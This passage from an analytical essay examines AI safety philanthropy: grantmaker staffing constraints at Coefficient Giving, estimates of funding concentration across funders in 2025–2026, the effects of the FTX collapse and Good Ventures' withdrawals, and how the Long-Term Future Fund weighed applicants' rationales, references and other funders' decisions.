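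Muehlhauser disagreed with the six-year figure, and Hazell said his answer had been misunderstood. Muehlhauser's team had hired four people, including Hazell, straight out of university or during or soon after graduate school. All four, he wrote, moved a great deal of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. (According to one commenter, all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) But the team could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced people to manage them.

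The technical team has a different problem. Mendel wrote that it looks for people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom do not want to leave research. When he received his offer in 2024, the organisation told him he was the last candidate under consideration. In late 2025 his team wanted to hire three or four more grantmakers, and he doubted it would find enough. By contrast, Coefficient Giving said that most of the jobs in its spring 2026 round, which did not include his team, required no deep technical expertise.

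One remedy would be to accept weaker candidates. Mendel said his team would lower its bar slightly, but that lowering it a lot would have "diffuse long-term negative effects". He did not specify the effects, and conceded that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

Bergal had already tried something like this at the Long-Term Future Fund, and had become less hopeful about it because of the extra checking she had to do. She was fairly confident that lowering the bar would lead to worse grants, but did not know how much worse, or whether faster decisions might make up for it. The fund's experiments also made Parikh less keen on hiring people close to the bar, and keener on creating junior positions with more managers to support them.

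Kagan, the former manager who thought the shortage of time had limited the fund's choices, wanted it to hire people with more time and less expertise. She believed the fund had recruited from too narrow a group, and that a fair number of people could do the job well with enough hours, training and guidance. She had not done the hiring herself and said she might be wrong.

Bergal's experience does not really contradict Kagan's proposal. Her weaker evaluators were part-time, had little training and depended on one part-time chair to check their work. Kagan wanted to change those conditions as well as the level of expertise. The four early hires on Muehlhauser's team had managers and full-time jobs, so they are a closer test of the proposal, and their results support it. But Muehlhauser judged them largely by how much money they moved, which is weak evidence of whether they chose well.

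The crucial limit on delegating assessments to junior grantmakers is the time seniors spend checking their work. Suppose a senior grantmaker needs 4 hours to assess an application and has 40 hours a week, enough for 10 applications. If juniors do the first assessment but the senior still spends 2 hours rereading each application, the limit rises to 20. If the senior has to reread only a quarter of them, it rises to 80. To reduce checking, Joel Becker, a commenter on Bergal's post, proposed training juniors mainly to recognise possible harm and letting them approve grants below a certain level of risk without a second check.

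The scheme depends on juniors rating the risk correctly. This may be their weakest skill, if Parikh was right that experienced managers see harm in grants that others consider marginal.

A shortage of senior staff time to approve grants can also slow them. In *$500M+/year in GCR spending*, a discussion of jobs at Open Philanthropy, a staff member said grants were slow because they needed sign-off from senior decision-makers who had very little time. If approval is what delays grants, hiring more investigators would only lengthen the queue. Coefficient Giving's move to a single sign-off besides the investigator's should have eased this.

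How high the hiring bar should be also depends on how much value is lost by waiting. Unspent money can still be granted next year, so making one fewer hire may only delay grants. Suppose each year of delay reduces the good a dollar can do by 20%, and a weaker hire would choose grants that do 70% as much good per dollar as a strong hire's. Spending a dollar now through the weaker hire gives 70 cents of value, and waiting a year for the strong one gives 80. If the search takes two years, waiting gives only 64 cents, so the weaker hire is the better choice, provided that checking their work doesn't take too much senior time.

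Some people think delay does much more harm than that. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political opportunities close and talented people choose their careers in the meantime. 80,000 Hours gives an example from Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which provided seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start a new organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought a slower decision would probably have meant no grant at all. A funder that believes such cases are common, and that AI may transform the world within a few years, has a strong reason to lower its hiring bar more than slightly.

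There may also be a limit to how fast a team can grow. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had gone from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. It guessed that growing much faster than this, or than Mendel's team, could reduce quality, though no funder had said so publicly.

### Are founders scarcer than grantmakers?

A competing explanation is that there are too few organisations to fund. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the field needed more organisations because existing ones could not grow fast enough to absorb the available talent. He had recently started one, Apollo Research, and acknowledged the bias.

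*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay by a leader of MATS, made a broader version of this case. Applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing 1.5 times a year, and those from would-be trainees even faster, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25 times a year. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, short of the essay's target of 10 to 100 times. The essay named training programmes and founders as the main constraints, and blamed a culture that gives researchers higher status and often better pay. It also accused grantmakers of holding back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. Its author disclosed an interest, having built such an organisation.

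In the replies, a critic who had helped select applicants for the Long-Term Future Fund objected that growth makes selection harder. Many rejected applicants will keep trying and learn to present themselves better, so an impressive application becomes less informative. The critic also expected many young founders to end up selling AI companies model-training environments only loosely related to safety. The MATS leader knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. If the critic is still right about selection, more founders would increase the need for careful grantmakers.

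*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data on founders. It offered a guess that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, but no estimate of how many survive. It identified no incubator (a programme that helps founders start organisations) that had published evidence of a shortage of promising applicants. It suggested that the field could probably use more founders, but that there might already be enough founders and too little support for them.

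Coefficient Giving's own staff describe shortages of both grantmaker time and good applications. In its spring hiring call, the organisation said it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate, while Muehlhauser wrote that many critical gaps remained for which it had received no good applications. His answer to the second problem was for grantmakers to spend more time looking for founders, which is how his team had found many of the people behind its new organisations outside its own networks. In a smaller example from 80,000 Hours, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The group had considered the idea before, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

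The two explanations therefore overlap, and they differ on how many hours of searching it takes to find a good founder. If it takes a few hundred, hiring grantmakers is a good way to get more founders. If capable people keep refusing, or accept and then fail, more searching will not help much. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026) suggests one way to shorten the search. It argues that open calls require each applicant to know what the field needs and be able to carry out the work, although few people can do both. A funder could get the strategy from one person and look for someone else to run the project. But the people with the best sense of what is missing tend to have influential jobs already and rarely want to leave them.

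### How to tell the explanations apart

Total spending will not settle whether a shortage of grantmaker time holds the money back, because a few very large grants can raise the total without any new staff. More useful evidence would show what extra staff time produces and why good proposals or organisations go without money.

| Observation | If staff time is the limit | If founders are the limit | If the funding bar is the limit |
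|---|---|---|---|
| A team doubles its grantmakers | It makes about twice as many grants of similar quality | Each new founder takes longer to find, and quality falls | Most known funding gaps remain |
| Outsiders assess proposals that staff had no time to evaluate | Many clear the funder's bar | Few are worth funding | Many are worthwhile but below the bar |
| Incubators publish figures on their applicants | Many fundable teams are waiting for a decision | Few teams are fundable | Funders have considered and rejected many reasonable teams |

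Coefficient Giving could provide some of this evidence by publishing how many proposals it rejects for lack of time and how often each of Muehlhauser's four reasons explains a grantee's funding gap. To test Mendel's claim, outside researchers could rate a random sample of the technical team's grants from before and after the team tripled in size, without knowing which grants came from which period. Ratings made two or three years after each grant would be better, because the reviewers could judge results instead of plans.

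The spring 2026 hiring round offers another test of whether time spent searching can make up for a shortage of founders, but only if Coefficient Giving tracks the number of new organisations per grantmaker and how many of them are still doing useful work two years later. Total spending is a weaker measure because Coefficient Giving's grants grew while it was recruiting and it also relaxed its approval process, so a rise could have several causes.

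## How concentrated is the money, and how concentrated is the judgement?

Coefficient Giving's staffing and funding bar matter to the whole field because it is by far the largest funder. The table shows estimates of what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026, taken from the 1 November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running survey published by the funding platform Manifund. The last column gives the funders' own statements as a check.

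| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the funder has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | $351M in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building; over $1B in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Over $130M in grants nearly final in June; no list by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Over $75M in 2025 across all causes; 2026 "substantially bigger" |
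| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Up to $100M in 2026 across all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | Over $60M raised by August; about $100M planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | $34M recommended in 2025; $63M in the main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | About $45M in its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Over $30M raised since 2023 |
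| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Over $10M for 27 projects; no total for 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | About $9M by November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | $10M | €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | $7M by November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1M | $4M | $1.2M in 2025, as the Long-Term Future Fund |

Total AI safety funding is about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share was about 72% in 2025 and is forecast to be about 54% in 2026.

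Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A single supplier scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. These funders score about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,300 for 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, a little under two for 2025 and about three for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 5,200 of the 5,400 points in 2025, so a few more small funds would barely have changed the score.

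In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved a single grant of $160 million for Resolution, slightly more than all the other listed funders combined gave in 2025.

### How far to trust the figures

Coefficient Giving does not publish all its grants. The Bulletin's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public lists, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the $85 million may not be for AI. But Coefficient Giving reported $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which is more than the whole AI list, so that list must be incomplete. With $351 million instead of $409 million, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 would be 69% and the index about 5,000.

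The gap is much wider for 2026. In mid-October the two lists showed about $287 million for the year so far, although Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone. Neither list included the Resolution grant or a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research.

Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. These sums are small next to the total.

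Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure for 2026 is harder to interpret, because its staff have described it in two ways. In the spring hiring call, they described it as the budget for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. In September, Coefficient Giving wrote that its AI work alone was on track to pass $1 billion, and counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. The September figure is probably the better guide, because it is later and more specific.

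The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain large entry. The Bulletin's compiler estimated it from grants that the foundation was still finalising in June and from its spending plans across several programmes. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's $40 million also looks high, since the fund says it has raised a little over $30 million since 2023. The next table shows the 2026 figures under different assumptions.

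| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The Bulletin's figures are right | 54% | 3,300 |
| The OpenAI Foundation pays nothing this year | 62% | 4,200 |
| $200M of Coefficient Giving's $1B goes to biosecurity | 48% | 2,800 |
| Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund only pass on other funders' money | 56% | 3,500 |

Coefficient Giving still accounts for about half the total or more in every row. The list leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so a university lab with a state grant, or a researcher who could take a job at a company, depends on these funders less than the figures suggest. A think tank or an independent evaluator usually has fewer alternatives.

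### Whose money it is, and who chooses

The Bulletin counts money under the organisation that directs it, which often does not own it. The 54% figure is therefore a better measure of Coefficient Giving's influence over decisions than of Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the money.

Other people now decide where some of the couple's money goes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the fund's part-time evaluators recommended. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share a group of evaluators.

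Good Ventures supplied four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's money across all causes in 2025. If it supplies the same share of Coefficient Giving's AI money in 2026, the couple would provide about $834 million, or 45% of the listed total, including Moskovitz's other gifts. If it supplies nearly all of the AI money, their share would be about 56%. Both figures are close to Coefficient Giving's 54%, but the couple's share and Coefficient Giving's share no longer cover the same grants.

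New donors have also turned to the same advisers. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) explains that Open Philanthropy shifted towards working with other donors in 2024 because Good Ventures was approaching its founders' planned level of spending. By late 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff were regularly advising more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. Based on the growth Coefficient Giving reported, these and other outside donors supplied at most about 15% of the money it directed in 2024 and about 20% in 2025. Its team for working with donors grew from 2 people to 10 in 2025.

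Open Philanthropy's staff said that those donors turned down most of its recommendations, though they accepted enough for many of the recommended groups to get money. So the donors apparently added independent decisions to the field as well as money, but they chose only among projects that somebody else had already picked out.

Judgement was far more concentrated than money in Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview is now closing. The fund pooled gifts from about 2,000 people, while Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Those six chose grants on behalf of the donors, most of whom presumably did not want to study AI safety proposals themselves.

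Staff numbers give another rough measure of how concentrated judgement is. Coefficient Giving has 75 of the 140 full-time-equivalent AI safety staff counted in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, also 54%. The count omits part-time evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, who allocate a growing amount of money, so Coefficient Giving's share of the people choosing grants is probably a little lower.

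Formally separate funders also share people. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund both now advise the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. The head of that programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Hazell went from Coefficient Giving to Astralis. People who move bring their knowledge of which groups are good, and probably some of their old employer's assumptions. An applicant who approaches five funders may therefore get fewer than five independent opinions.

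Coefficient Giving's AI staff disagree about which grants clear the funding bar, and one team plans specifically for AI transforming the world within a few years. But they all work for the same leadership and advise the same main donor, so none of them can easily fund something the donor has ruled out.

### What it means to depend on one donor

A recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often about 80% of the budget of the groups it backed. At that share, declining to renew a grant would nearly amount to shutting the group down, unless another funder stepped in quickly.

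A large grantee such as Redwood Research would find it hard to replace Coefficient Giving's funding. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood is about $35 million a year for two years, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. Only a handful of other funders could replace that grant, and they have other commitments.

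Dependence on a single donor also has advantages for the grantee. Redwood can plan two years ahead, and the research group Epoch AI recently received a three-year, $68 million renewal of its funding. A group that raised the same money from ten donors would spend more time on fundraising and could lose one of them every year. Shocks from a single donor are less frequent but much worse, and AI safety groups have had two since 2022.

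### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August, according to a researcher's tally of public grant lists. In the same tally, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million for the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million. Within months of opening, the Future Fund was supplying more than a quarter of the four funders' money. The concentration index for the four was about 4,700, and without the Future Fund it would have been about 7,500. The Future Fund's money was far less secure than it looked, but by this measure the field was less concentrated in 2022 than in 2025.

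Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a non-profit research lab building an AI research assistant, $1.5 million for a Cornell professor's work on alignment theory, and $490,000 for a programme that taught students about machine learning safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many grantees then had to return money they had received after 11 August, so some lost funds they already had as well as payments they were expecting.

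Open Philanthropy took on much of the rescue, and that work filled Cotra's first months as a grantmaker. More people also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, almost twice its total for 2022. Some grantees must have found replacement funding this way, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many projects survived and how many ended. The collapse also left the surviving projects more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

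Moskovitz saw the Future Fund as a sign that more large funders were on the way, though he did not think two were enough. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), he wrote that he again became fixated on the lack of other funders after FTX collapsed.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

That discussion was about the second shock, Good Ventures' announcement in June 2024 that it would leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near future. Good Ventures explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many strategies, and acknowledged that it was probably giving up some good opportunities. It also said that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff.

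The announcement did not list the areas, but a commenter named the ones they knew of: gene editing, digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), and the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates such as shrimp. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference venue, also lost its eligibility for grants.

Moskovitz wrote that each area took up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress. He felt responsible for what grantees did, whether or not he had known about it. He feared that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He had first tried to pick out the troublesome grants one by one, but couldn't predict which ones would cause trouble, so he withdrew from whole areas. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's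 judgement enough.

This is the clearest evidence that the donor and the staff can disagree, and that the donor's view prevails. Coefficient Giving's approval rate of over 99.5% could not show such a disagreement. Open Philanthropy's good opinion was no longer enough for the grantees to secure funding.

Good Ventures was then giving about $600 million a year, so the cut was less than about $30 million a year across all causes, but it was a large part of some grantees' budgets. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on the foundation to fund much of its recent work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, promised to fund Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the organisation's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Rethink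 Priorities also believed that it had lost significant funding for digital sentience, and had found only short-term replacements.

The Navigation Fund once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but the money does not seem to have arrived, and the plan is no longer on its website.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, complained about Open Philanthropy as well as its donor, Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had delayed for six months and then, about 14 months before the announcement, refused to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He said its staff had also repeatedly discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help more donors give money away. If he was right, the dominant funder had made it harder for alternatives to appear. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if that had happened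 and that he also wanted more funders.

Another participant doubted that Open Philanthropy's money could have done much to diversify funding, since a grant programme that depends on the largest funder is not an independent source. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and operating costs, so that other donors could use the system. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but nobody in the thread denied that Open Philanthropy had turned the project down. In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz became one of its funders, though he had written two years earlier that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community.

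Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's staff said they could find other donors for such work and lacked only good proposals. A critic replied that this underrated the problem, because the other donors refused most recommendations and founders who expect a refusal never start. The two accounts are compatible, since discouraging potential founders would reduce the number of proposals. Neither side could point to a list of rejected or abandoned projects.

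The recommender who gave the 80% figure also estimated that groups in the areas Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that in the 2024 round they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. These are one person's guesses, though based on an unusually close view. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave over $19 million in that round, above its planned maximum of $15 million, and still could not fill all the gaps.

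Good Ventures relaxed its position after about 15 months. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that the foundation was again open to work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy work case by case. By then, researchers who depended on the money had either found another source, as Rethink Priorities partly had, or moved on to other work. Other limits don't depend on funders' preferences. Foundations cannot pay for political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States do not want to seem influenced by an American donor.

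### New donors, tied to the same companies

The field has attracted few large new donors since then. In mid-2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. The German investor Jan Beckers has since committed €50 million through the GTR AI Safety Fund, which is less than 1% of a year's total.

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Smith reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion a year, but the share for AI safety is unknown. Smith expected Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money. Berger said he had basically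 no idea how much would reach Coefficient Giving, because the donors at Anthropic were just a lot of individuals.

If that happens, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the money could fall sharply while Coefficient Giving's share of the decisions stayed the same or grew. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the new money depends on two listings, and a fall in the value of AI companies would hit most of the new donors at the same time. FTX's collapse showed its grantees the risk of relying on a funder whose wealth rests on one business. Cash that shareholders put into a foundation after a listing and sale would be much safer, but pledges made before the sale would not. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and it says it has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

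## What do funders go by when they cannot check a proposal?

Short-staffed funds already have to judge projects without the time or knowledge to test their main claims, and donors who are new to AI safety will soon have to do the same. Grantmakers can judge the applicant from past work, references and shared acquaintances, or follow another funder's decision. One suspicion is that they go by the applicant's impact rationale instead, so the most persuasive story gets the money.

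The best evidence on how funders weigh the three comes from managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, who wrote openly about their decisions in 2022 and 2023.

### What the rationale decides

Zhang guessed that the fund might immediately reject more than half of its applications because they lacked a plausible story, which suggests that the rationale mattered a good deal. But when managers rejected an application they had taken seriously, he wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, it was usually because they doubted the applicant's general ability or fit for that particular project. He added that the fund's own poor vetting could also be to blame.

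The fund's busiest year gives a rough idea of the numbers. If half of the 878 applications were rejected at once for lacking a plausible story, 439 were left, and the fund approved 263 of them, or 60%. It rejected the other 176 after a serious look, mostly because of the person applying. On these figures, the most common reason for rejection was the lack of a plausible story. But the story only had to be plausible, and among applicants who passed that test, the person mattered most.

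According to Zhang, people outside the fund often took a rejection to mean that it did not make grants in some subject or country. More often, its managers had not yet seen an applicant there whom they thought right for the work, so a rationale that failed for one applicant could succeed for another.

A year later, in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang wrote that the main reason for rejections was instead that the expected results did not justify the cost. The two statements are compatible, since the expected results depend on who does the work. But a weak idea or a high price could also make a project not worth its cost, and nobody has published a count of the fund's reasons.

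Managers also had their own views about which work mattered. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, described cases where one manager thought a research project could be enormously important while colleagues thought it was useless. A manager who backs such a project relies on a theory of change that may not be the applicant's.

The rationale can also show how well an applicant thinks. A grantmaker who cannot tell whether the research will succeed can still notice whether the applicant has read the earlier work in the area. Zhang worried about applicants who did not know that work, or who knew it but could not explain why their own project was different or better. He did not insist on novelty, so an applicant could argue that a question deserved ten years of work and had received only two, as long as the application made that argument openly.

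The suspicion that funders rely on applicants' stories is therefore partly right about the fund. An application seems to have needed a good enough rationale to be considered further, after which the fund's view of the applicant mostly decided the outcome. But this evidence comes from managers' recollections and one manager's guess, and it mostly concerns rejections. Ideas may still explain why some applications were funded, even if most rejections were because of the applicant.

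At Open Philanthropy in 2023, the order was partly reversed because Cotra relied largely on referrals from advisers. A new applicant had to know someone before anyone read the rationale. By 2026 Coefficient Giving had larger teams and open calls, and its staff often reshaped proposals, so the fund's experience is a weak guide to how Coefficient chooses grants now.

### Judging the person

Past work is the most direct evidence about a person, and a funder that has supported someone before has already seen some of it. Zhang listed nine anonymised cases in which a fund had rejected or doubted an application. He thought the most common reason might be that the fund had paid for the applicant's earlier research and found the results mediocre. In another case, the applicant sounded clever and had a promising proposal, but had produced nothing from an earlier grant, not even a negative result, and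 had not explained why.

References matter most when nobody at the fund can judge the work. Zhang wrote that managers sometimes considered projects that none of them believed in, because the applicant had done useful work before or was endorsed by people who had. Managers disagreed about how much weight to give past work and endorsements.

Even when the fund sought expert advice, it often found the expert through people it knew. In one of Zhang's cases, an academic wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline with few members in the field. Zhang asked around until he found an acquaintance in the same general discipline whom his colleagues could vouch for. The acquaintance did not know the applicant's speciality, but thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the discipline's standards. Most applications got less scrutiny than this, but it was still one person's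 opinion of the applicant's record and did not test the proposal itself.

Grantmakers save a lot of time by relying on people they know. One of the fund's managers wrote that applicants from inside the community, or with easily recognised credentials, often take much less effort to evaluate than strangers. The manager had come to see reliability and professionalism as more important, and to think that people usually do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience. These are sensible reasons to consider who is applying. But the manager also thought that too much insularity would probably harm the community in the long run, and found the balance hard to strike.

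Kagan was more critical in her comment on Bergal's post. She wrote that the fund's managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so applicants they knew of were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found people in the effective altruism community and the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong, but was much less likely to notice promising people elsewhere. She blamed a lack of time and support, and thought that many effective altruism organisations had a milder form of the same problem. She had left the fund because of other work after FTX collapsed, and did not return because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision.

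The fund's data on how applicants heard of it are consistent with her account. A manager looked at around 200 of the top applications and estimated that 50% to 60% of the applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, 10% to 15% through training programmes such as MATS, and less than 5% through an online search. But these figures describe who applied, and a fund that grew out of a community will hear from its members first. Another manager wrote that the fund had made few grants to people in developing countries mainly because it had received few relevant applications from them. Nobody has compared known and unknown applicants with equally good proposals, which would be necessary to show that the managers favoured people they knew.

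Shared networks also create conflicts of interest. At first, Zhang withdrew from decisions even when he had only a slight connection to the applicant. He later decided that this made for worse grants, because the managers with the most conflicts often knew the most about the applicant. Under his new rules, he would always withdraw for a romantic partner, very probably for an employer or housemate, and probably for a close friend. For looser connections, he told his colleagues and took part by default. He also tried not to become too friendly with grantees. His rules are a reasonable compromise, but they still allow grantmakers to judge applications from acquaintances most of the time.

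### Why a good rationale can stop counting

Reputation matters more when weak applicants can also write convincing rationales. For example, suppose 100 people apply to a fund and 20 of their projects are strong. If 90% of the strong projects and 30% of the weak ones come with a convincing rationale, that makes 18 strong projects and 24 weak ones. A grantmaker who finds a rationale convincing can then raise their estimate of the chance that the project is strong from 20% to 43% (18 in 42).

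Now suppose weak applicants have learned what grantmakers like to read, and 80% of them write a convincing rationale. The same 18 strong projects are mixed in with 64 weak ones, so a convincing application has an 18 in 82 (22%) chance of being strong, and the grantmaker learns almost nothing by reading it.

In general, by Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of strong projects with a convincing rationale ÷ share of weak projects with one)

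Before a funder reads the rationale, the odds that a project is strong are 1 to 4. At first the fraction is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so a convincing rationale raises the odds to 3 to 4. Later the fraction is 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125, so the odds barely change. The rationale also becomes much less useful for screening. At first, a fund that rejects every unconvincing application rejects 58 of the 100, including 2 strong projects. Later it rejects only 18, still including 2 strong projects.

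Suppose the grantmaker can also ask for a reference from someone they trust. Strong applicants can provide one 60% of the time and weak applicants 15% of the time, whether or not their rationale is convincing. The table shows the chance that a project is strong, given what the grantmaker knows.

| What the grantmaker knows | 30% of weak applicants write convincingly | 80% of weak applicants write convincingly |
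|---|---|---|
| Convincing rationale only | 43% | 22% |
| Convincing rationale and a trusted reference | 75% | 53% |
| Convincing rationale, but no trusted reference | 26% | 12% |

If the fund backs any project with at least a 25% chance of being strong, it starts by funding everyone with a convincing rationale, with or without a reference. Once weak applicants write better, it funds only applicants who also have a reference. The reference is no more informative than before, since it is four times as common among strong applicants as among weak ones in both columns, but funding now depends on it. About 7 of the 18 strong applicants with convincing rationales are rejected because they don't have one.

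This treats a missing reference as a bad sign, which is unfair to people from outside the network. A careful grantmaker would realise that hardly any outsiders have a trusted reference, however good they are. Suppose 10% of strong outsiders have one and 5% of weak ones do. Then a missing reference lowers the chance that an outsider with a convincing rationale is strong only from 22% to 21%. That is still below the fund's 25% threshold, so even a grantmaker with no bias against strangers would reject this one, who has no easy way to prove that the project is good. When weak applicants wrote less convincing rationales, the same stranger would have had a 42% chance of being strong and would have got the grant.

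The percentages are made up, and nobody has measured how often weak applicants to AI safety funds write convincing rationales. But the effect would go in the same direction with other numbers as long as weak applicants improve faster than strong ones, which is likely if strong applicants already write well and rejected ones keep trying. A grantmaker could avoid the problem by testing the project itself, perhaps with a technical reviewer.

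The fund did historically pay for many people to move into important fields where they could not yet do productive work, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (2024). In the 2023 question-and-answer session, one manager wrote that the main expected benefit of many modest grants to new alignment researchers was the chance that the researcher would turn out to be surprisingly good, rather than the work the grant paid for.

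Being new to research was therefore less of a handicap than being unknown to everyone the managers trusted. A trainee from a programme like MATS has a mentor who can write a reference, while an experienced engineer in a country with no AI safety group may have a much longer record but nobody the fund knows to vouch for it. Asked about junior applicants in AI governance, one manager emphasised experience of fairly independent research and access to good mentors, which helps people who have already found a mentor. Another emphasised a promising person or proposal.

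### Following another funder, and adverse selection

Grantmakers can also save time by relying on a funder that has already evaluated the applicant. Kagan wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation for the ambitious new organisations that took the fund longest to assess.

Zhang disagreed, at least about his own decisions, writing that Open Philanthropy's verdict did not play a large part in his evaluations. However, if Open Philanthropy had funded a project, he spent less time checking for reputational harm, which he thought it was good at avoiding. In technical areas it knew well, such as biosecurity, he might ask it to explain its decision briefly. The fund had also spent less time on organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, because Open Philanthropy gave money to the fund and did not want to pay for the same organisations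 twice. Zhang expected to further reduce Open Philanthropy's influence on his thinking.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. Kagan was describing large grants to new organisations during a period when the managers were very short of time, and Zhang agreed that an outside evaluation was welcome when it saved time. Neither counted how often the fund had followed Open Philanthropy.

Funders can also learn from other funders' refusals. Proposals that reach a funder still unfunded tend to be worse than they look, because better-informed funders have already declined them. This is called adverse selection. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, compared it to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If other funders could have paid for a project, a donor's gift makes a difference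 only when all of them have chosen not to, so the donor should ask what they knew.

The cases in Zhang's post show what that could be. He changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the projects.

- An academic proposed what looked like a new line of research on existential safety, in a subject that none of the fund's managers knew. A respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was a common line of inquiry there, not a new one as the application claimed.
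- An application was full of fashionable terms and had a few endorsements from community members. After reading it carefully and discussing it, the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.
- Another funder had rejected an applicant. When Zhang asked why, he heard of serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could do damage.
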